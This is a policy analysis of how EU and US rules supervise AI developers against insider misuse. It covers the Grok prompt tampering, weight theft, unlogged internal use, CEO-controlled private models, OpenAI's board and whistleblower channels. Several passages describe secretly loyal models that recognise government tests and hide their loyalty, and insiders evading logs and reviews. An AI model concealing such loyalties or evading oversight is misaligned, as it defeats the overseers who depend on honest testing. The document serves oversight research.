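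In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, xAI's founder. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. He said xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

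At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated the company's policies, according to a statement quoted by IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person bypassed the existing review process. xAI did not disclose who made the change, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

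Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether this answer was connected to the prompt change. xAI later blamed the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

xAI promised three things:

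- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change;
- to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without a review;
- to have a team on duty day and night to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Outsiders can read the published prompts, but only xAI can confirm that Grok is running the same text. The new checks are even harder for outsiders to judge because xAI did not specify them.

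The public accounts of both changes are based on xAI's own statements. Its explanation may well be true, but no outside body is known to have examined the record of who changed what. The May answers were so strange that users could hardly miss them, but a subtler change might have lasted for months.

If the same prompt change happened in December 2026, xAI would probably not have to report it to any authority. California requires a report when someone modifies the weights and a person is hurt, but this change didn't alter the weights. New York and Illinois will use the same definition from January 2027. The White House accord's published terms don't mention prompt changes.

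The European position is less clear, because xAI signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. The company would have to tell the AI Office if Grok's answers led to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to someone's health. Some hateful answers might meet that test. Bypassing a review is also a security failure, but the Code requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach when its model led to the breach, and in this case an employee caused the breach that led to the answers.

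Appendix 4 would not have helped much either. One of its objectives is to reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's "training and use", which seems to cover a secretly altered prompt. But the measure it lists for this is checking the training data, and the incident did not involve the training data.

The AI Office would, however, be unusually well equipped to investigate. Signatories must include the system prompt in their Model Reports, so officials could compare the version they received with the one that produced the answers. Because Grok is part of X, officials could also use their inspection powers over AI in very large platforms.

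### An engineer copies the weights

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer has permission to work with the weights of an unreleased model and copies them to a private device. The developer has other models on the European market, and nobody has yet used the stolen copy to hurt anyone.

| | Duty to prevent the theft | Duty to report it | Can a public authority see the access logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
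| EU AI Act | Yes, through adequate cybersecurity; signatories also owe the measures in Appendix 4 or substitutes | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, on request, but the company extracts them |
| California | Only to follow the practices in its own framework | No, unless someone dies or is injured | Not under SB 53 |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | Not under the RAISE Act, though the state office can require more reporting |
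| Illinois | As in California, from 2028 | As in California, from 2027 | No, but a private auditor may from 2028 |
| UK and US institutes | No | No | Only if the company agrees |
| White House accord | None that mentions weights | None in the published terms | No, and the company's auditor only if the contract allows |

Only the EU requires the company both to guard against this theft and to report it before anyone is hurt. If the company never meant to release the model, it could argue that the AI Act doesn't apply. It could also argue that the theft wasn't exfiltration, because the AI Office's glossary defines exfiltration as access or transfer by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor", and this engineer was allowed to use the weights. The second argument is weak because exfiltration is only one example of a serious cybersecurity breach.

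If an alert stopped the engineer before the copy was complete, the attempt might count only as a near miss, which doesn't need a separate incident report. The company would still have to revise its Model Report if the attempt seriously undermined its case that the model's risks were acceptable.

The duty to report also depends on what the company notices. The Code requires alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, which give the company a good chance of noticing a theft. But the Code's list of records that signatories must keep for the AI Office includes the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, and doesn't mention access logs. A company that discovered a theft a year later might have no logs left to send. Once it has reported a theft, it must keep the information it gathered for at least five years.

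### An administrator uses a model without a record

Suppose an administrator who runs the servers for a new model spends a weekend using it for a private project, and the company's records show no sign of it.

Hardly any rule requires the company to prevent this. Signatories of the Code must protect their models against unauthorised access, but the administrator is authorised to use those servers, so a check of the access list would find nothing wrong. The Code also requires companies to leave a safety margin in their risk assessments in case someone deactivates a safeguard, so a careful signatory should at least consider the possibility. In the three states, the company would have broken a rule only if its framework had promised to record all internal use. The White House accord requires controls on models during training, which might reveal the project if the model did something alarming.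 The institutes' agreements impose no duty.

No regime clearly requires the developer to report the administrator's weekend work in itself. If the administrator used the model to attack another company, the Code would require the developer to report within five days of learning that the model was involved. State laws would probably require no report unless someone died or was injured, and even then lawyers could dispute whether the administrator's access was unauthorised.

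The right to see logs is also of limited help. The AI Office could demand every record of the model's use and receive genuine records that omit anything done while logging was off. It would learn more by checking whether logging works and who can switch it off.

The European Commission's rules for evaluations would allow such a test, because evaluators may ask for the same access as employees. They could use the model from an administrator's account and then ask the company what its records show. They would have to leave the company's logging on for this test, although the Regulation lets them have it switched off for their own visits.

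Records of chip use might also reveal the project, because a large model needs many chips to run and data centre operators normally measure how heavily their chips are used. A supervisor could compare those measurements with the company's list of who used which model. None of the regimes expressly requires anyone to make that comparison.

### Who checks

By early December 2026, no public authority was known to have inspected a frontier developer's access logs or its list of people who can copy model weights. In August, the AI Office asked some developers how they keep people from stealing a model. It can compare their answers with their Model Reports, which also come from the developers.

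The Code relies on security testing and periodic checks of staff integrity inside the company. The company needs an outside security review only if its own expertise is inadequate, and it is the first to judge whether that is so. Illinois will require an auditor from 2028, who could ask to see the register of weights and the dates of the access checks if the company has promised them in its framework.

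A developer has its own reasons to guard against theft. An administrator's private project, however, may use only some of the developer's computing time but could do far more harm to the people it targets. Management therefore has less reason to pay for thorough records of internal use, and the rules add little incentive.

Document requests are also weak when the suspect is an administrator, because an administrator usually has to retrieve the logs that officials ask for. The suspect could end up preparing the evidence. A supervisor could largely avoid this problem if it had the right to choose who retrieves the records or to watch them being retrieved. Article 91 doesn't give the AI Office either right, and the state laws don't give their offices either one.

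## Company leadership as a risk

The Code of Practice lists senior managers among the insiders who might attack a developer, but it leaves guarding against them to the developer's managers and directors. American rules hardly treat leaders as a threat.

### Senior managers in the Code of Practice

The AI Office's glossary lists senior management as its first example of an insider threat. The definition covers "hostile operations" by people with access to sensitive resources, which fits a head of research who secretly copies the weights for a rival. It fits less well when a chief executive orders staff to build a private model, because the company has in a sense approved the work, and its lawyers could argue that nobody acted against it.

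Appendix 1.1 includes concentration of power among the examples that a signatory must draw on when it lists the risks from a model. But the only risks that every signatory must treat as systemic are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a company may consider concentration of power and decide that it isn't a systemic risk.

That decision would be fairly easy to defend. A systemic risk must be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model, and a model that one person uses in secret may never reach them. But the Code also lists two signs of systemic risk that point the other way: a few people can trigger the harm, or the harm is hard to reverse. Harm caused by an executive with a very capable model could meet both conditions.

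Measure 8.1 divides the work of managing systemic risk among people inside the company. A signatory can comply by arranging it like this:

- a committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company handles the risks;
- the executives who run research and products manage the risks from their own work;
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and may not run research or products as well;
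- someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with outside help "as appropriate".

Under Measure 8.2 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the company's management bodies make sure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, the company promotes a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and that the company doesn't retaliate against people who take information to the authorities.

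These arrangements work reasonably well if the suspect is the head of research, because the risk officer doesn't answer to that person and the head of audit can go to the board. They work less well if the suspect is the chief executive, because the risk officer works for the chief executive and the Code doesn't stop a chief executive from replacing the risk officer or the head of audit. The directors are the remaining check, and they get much of their information about the company from the chief executive.

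### The argument for outside supervision

The argument for supervising a developer's leaders from outside has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who run a developer can misuse its models or disable their safeguards.
2. They have great influence over the company's internal review.
3. Auditors whom the company hires depend on them for the contract and for access.
4. So an authority outside the company must decide what the review covers.

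The premises don't show that a public authority is necessary, because a board committee could also hire an auditor and write the questions without asking the chief executive. The argument needs the further premise that boards are too weak or too poorly informed to do this.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, provides the fullest support for the first premise. It examines how a few people could use AI to seize control of a state. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or leak it. AI that can do these people's jobs would remove that check.

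They describe three dangers. An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader. A chief executive could order such a workforce to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, which those models would pass on to their successors until an army or a ministry was using them. And a few executives could keep the most capable model for themselves, arguing that sharing it would be insecure or slow the company down. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, describes a similar scenario in which one executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and begin to pursue their own aims with it.

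These scenarios involve AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. No model did so across all such tasks in April 2025, and no frontier developer's leaders are publicly known to have used a model to seize power. But the premise is only that leaders can misuse models, which requires much less evidence. According to xAI, one employee got around a review and changed what Grok told its users. An executive with authority over the review could simply order such a change.

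In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of what happens when powerful people aren't accountable. They also give a reason to worry about junior staff instead, since engineers who train models have direct access to the weights and the data, and fewer people notice what they do. A chief executive who suddenly asked for a copy of the weights would attract attention, at least as long as the request had to go through a human engineer.

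Enron is also good evidence for the third premise, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned large fees from the company and approved its misleading accounts. To guard against this kind of conflict of interest, the Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer and full freedom to reach conclusions. This definition is strict, but it doesn't let the evaluator choose which systems to examine.

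The Volkswagen case is less helpful to supporters of public supervision. The company's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, so public testers passed the cars for years. A secretly loyal model could likewise recognise a government test and hide its loyalty. A supervisor therefore needs to see how the company built the model, as well as how the model behaves.

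### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board made the best-known attempt to remove the head of a frontier developer. On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him kept a seat.

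Nobody has shown that Altman misused a model. OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his firing, and the company published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the directors fired him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, and his conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI hasn't published the full review, so outsiders can't check the summary against it.

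The episode is more useful as evidence about boards. These directors had unusually strong legal powers because the nonprofit's duty was to its mission rather than to investors. They used those powers and lost within a week because staff and investors sided with the chief executive.

OpenAI's directors may also have known too little about what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman has disputed her account of events. If she is right, the board heard about the most important of the company's few products only when the public did, and would have had little chance of hearing about a secret one.

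Employees were decisive in 2023, and they might have been just as decisive if AI models were being amassed under the personal control of a chief executive. This safeguard doesn't depend on any law, but it weakens as AI takes over more of the employees' work, because a threat to resign matters less if the company can run without them.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general of Delaware and California now have some oversight of OpenAI's leadership under charity law. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, that is "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

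OpenAI had proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from both attorneys general, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025 they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions that include the following:

- On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the interests of shareholders.
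- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the for-profit company, but may attend its board meetings and receives what its directors receive on safety.
- Within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

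The last condition is modest, because the remaining directors may sit on both boards and so oversee themselves.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires senior people from OpenAI's for-profit company to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it changes who controls the company, rewrites its mission, weakens the nonprofit's right to appoint directors or moves its headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. If the two sides disagree about the terms, a San Francisco court decides.

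The attorney general meets OpenAI's senior people several times a year and can take the company to court, which is closer to supervision of a developer's leadership than anything in the state AI laws. But OpenAI helps set the agenda, and the memorandum gives the attorney general no right to inspect servers or question engineers. The attorney general also approved the restructuring "expressly and solely" on the basis of what OpenAI had provided.

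The committee's information has a similar weakness. Kolter receives the same information as the for-profit company's directors, so if the chief executive keeps a project from them, it won't be in Kolter's papers either. The committee is allowed to review how OpenAI develops models and could ask about secret projects, but someone would have to think to ask. Its best-defined power is to halt a release, which doesn't apply to a model the company keeps private.

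Critics of the restructuring differ on how much it achieved. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, the nonprofit used to control how the company was managed, but now controls little beyond safety decisions and the appointment of directors. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, saw the committee's powers and the rule about the mission as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

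Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit arguably tried to in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, but the outcome supports Weissman. The directors already had the legal power to dismiss Altman. The new conditions give them better information and clearer duties, but don't make staff or investors more likely to back them.

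Both attorneys general can act only because a charity controls OpenAI. They don't have this authority over Google, Meta or Anthropic, so this kind of oversight can't be a general solution to the risk from company leadership.

### Would a public authority do better?

A supervisor, like a board, would depend on the company's records, and the chief executive may have kept a project out of them. This is a strong objection to relying on document requests under Article 91 of the AI Act.

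A chief executive would find it harder to hide a private model from a supervisor who can talk to staff. Such a model needs chips, storage and, for now, people to train it. The chief executive would have to keep those people quiet, and an engineer who would never volunteer the secret might still be unwilling to lie to an official. Forethought recommends that developers tell trusted outsiders who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. An unexplained block of computing time would give the official a reason to ask about it.

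Officials may also lack the skill to detect a model's secret loyalty. Forethought acknowledges that detection could be very hard, especially if the developer is technically far ahead of its overseers. It proposes "alignment audits", in which an auditor looks for hidden objectives using the model's weights, its training data, the code that produced both, and that code's change history. Few public bodies could do this today. The British institute probably comes closest, but it has no right to the material an audit would need.

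Some of the proposed checks are much easier. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights as soon as training ends, and store copies of it in several places. If anyone later changes the weights, their fingerprint will no longer match the copies. A supervisor with very little expertise could hold one of the copies and check it against the model's current fingerprint every month. This would reveal tampering with the main model after training, but not a loyalty that someone had built in during training, or a second model on another server.

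The most serious objection is that a government may want the power for itself. Forethought lists heads of state, along with company executives, among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and civilian control of the military, cites research that democracies now erode more often through elected leaders expanding their own power than through classic coups. An official who discovered a model that obeys one person might report it, or might take it to a president who wants that kind of control.

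American law offers little protection if the government and a developer's leaders work together. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A chief executive who built a private model for the White House under such a contract could therefore face less legal risk in California than one who built it alone.

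This objection should affect the design of supervision more than the decision to have it. An examiner needs records, interviews and the right to watch tests, but not a copy of the model. That makes examination safer than Warner's bill of July 2026, which would send the weights to the NSA. Forethought would also share the information with others, including legislators from every major party and independent auditors, so that no single official could withhold or exploit it. Sharing it with more people makes a leak more likely, but a leaked report about who has access is much less dangerous than leaked weights.

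Government would still pose a danger if developers were left unsupervised. In June 2026, without any supervisory law, the White House used an export control order and an informal request to restrict who had access to American models. A law could at least state what officials may ask for and who must be told.

### A chief executive's private model

Suppose that in March 2027 the chief executive of a Californian developer asks three engineers to retrain the company's newest model. The new version follows only the chief executive's instructions, refuses none of them, and runs on servers that keep no logs. Nobody tells the board. The company sells models in Europe and has signed both the Code and the White House accord.

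| | What it would see | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, through the Model Report | A description of the private version, if the company includes it | Up to six months later if the original model is on the market; otherwise at its release, or never |
| AI Office, through a request | The company's answer to the questions asked | After officials think of asking |
| California and New York | A summary of the company's risk assessment, if it made one | In the next quarterly summary |
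| Illinois auditor | The company's controls, and perhaps a gap in them | 2028 at the earliest |
| UK and US institutes | Nothing, unless the company hands over the model | When the company chooses |
| Auditor and board committee under the accord | Whatever the contract covers and staff bring up | At the next audit or meeting |
| Attorneys general, if the company is OpenAI | What senior people tell them | At the next quarterly meeting |

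As written, the European rules look fairly good. In the Code, "model" normally includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, and "use" includes use by the developer itself. A Model Report must describe all versions in use and how their safeguards differ. A signatory also promises to use a model only after deciding that its risks are acceptable. If the original model is already on the market, the private version should therefore appear in the next report, and the secret project breaks the Code from the start.

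But the staff who write the report don't know about the private version. Even if one of them found out, the company would only have to send an update within five business days of "confirming" it, meaning after getting the approvals its own rules require. A chief executive who can withhold approval can therefore delay the update. If the original model was never on the market, the company could also argue that the AI Act doesn't cover purely internal models, which is disputed.

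A formal request would be harder to evade. If the AI Office asked for a list of every version of the model and everyone who can use each one, the company's lawyers would have to ask the engineers. Three people would then have to lie, or the chief executive would have to answer for them. Evaluators under Article 92 may ask for every level of employee access, which could include the chief executive's, but they would still need someone to tell them that the private version existed.

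California's rules are easier to avoid. A developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". One person's use is arguably not extensive, even if it does great damage. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. That exception would probably cover a safety manager who wrote that every model had safeguards, without knowing that the private one had none, and the company might try to use the manager's good faith as its own defense.

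Suppose the chief executive uses the model to break into a rival's network. Hacking is a crime whoever orders it, so the police could investigate once the rival noticed. The Code would require a report to the AI Office within five days after the company became aware that its model was involved. The chief executive was aware from the beginning, and the Commission could argue that the company therefore was too. If so, the deadline would pass before anyone else at the company knew about the break-in.

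A bank-style examiner might not find the model either, but could choose which engineers to interview and ask to speak to them alone. None of the regimes in the table gives an official that right over model development. For now, an authority would most likely learn of the project because one of the three engineers chose to disclose it.

### Reporting past the chief executive

The engineer could write to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure reporting channel that the office launched in November 2025. The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, that includes contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A director who suspected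 the chief executive could therefore use the tool too, which is valuable because a director may be outvoted or ignored within the company.

Reports must concern a suspected breach of the AI Act, though Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says they can also cover harmful practices that could affect fundamental rights, safety or public trust. After receiving a report, the AI Office could request information knowing exactly what to ask for, which would largely solve the problem of naming a model it didn't know about.

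Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The protection comes from a directive that member states apply through their own laws. An engineer in Paris could rely on it, but one in San Francisco probably couldn't use it against an American employer, so anonymity would matter more to them. If only three engineers worked on the project, overly precise questions from the Commission would soon reveal who had made the report.

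SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The developer must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the developer doesn't have to share the report or its responses with that person.

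The clause is useful because it lets the company withhold a complaint from the accused while the other directors hear it. But it only removes a duty to inform the accused and doesn't forbid anyone from doing so, and the other officers who receive the report may owe their jobs to the chief executive. The law requires only that the internal process be "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that an executive who might be the subject of a complaint could end up running that process. It adds that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to identify the person who complained.

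The engineer can also report directly to California's attorney general or a federal authority. Whether the law protects that engineer depends on two definitions. The protection for reporting a catastrophic risk applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who retrains models may not be one. The definition of catastrophic risk also mostly excludes attacks that a human directs, such as an attack by a model that does only what the chief executive orders.

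The engineer could get around both problems by reporting a suspected violation of the law, as any employee in California can. Breaking a published safety framework is such a violation. If the company had promised in its framework to log all internal use, the engineer could report the missing logs and mention what their absence hid. Otherwise, the engineer would have to find another violation, such as a false public statement. Contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, generally have no protection under these laws.

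The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, but a lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. Once the employee has shown that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. These protections don't guarantee that anyone will investigate the private model. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

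The board committee under the White House accord is another way to check company leadership. It could work well if auditors and the people who run the controls met the committee without the chief executive present, and if any engineer could ask for a meeting, but the published terms provide for neither. The committee also has to withstand a conflict with the person it investigates. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff decided the outcome of the conflict between the board and the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he could replace directors who questioned him.
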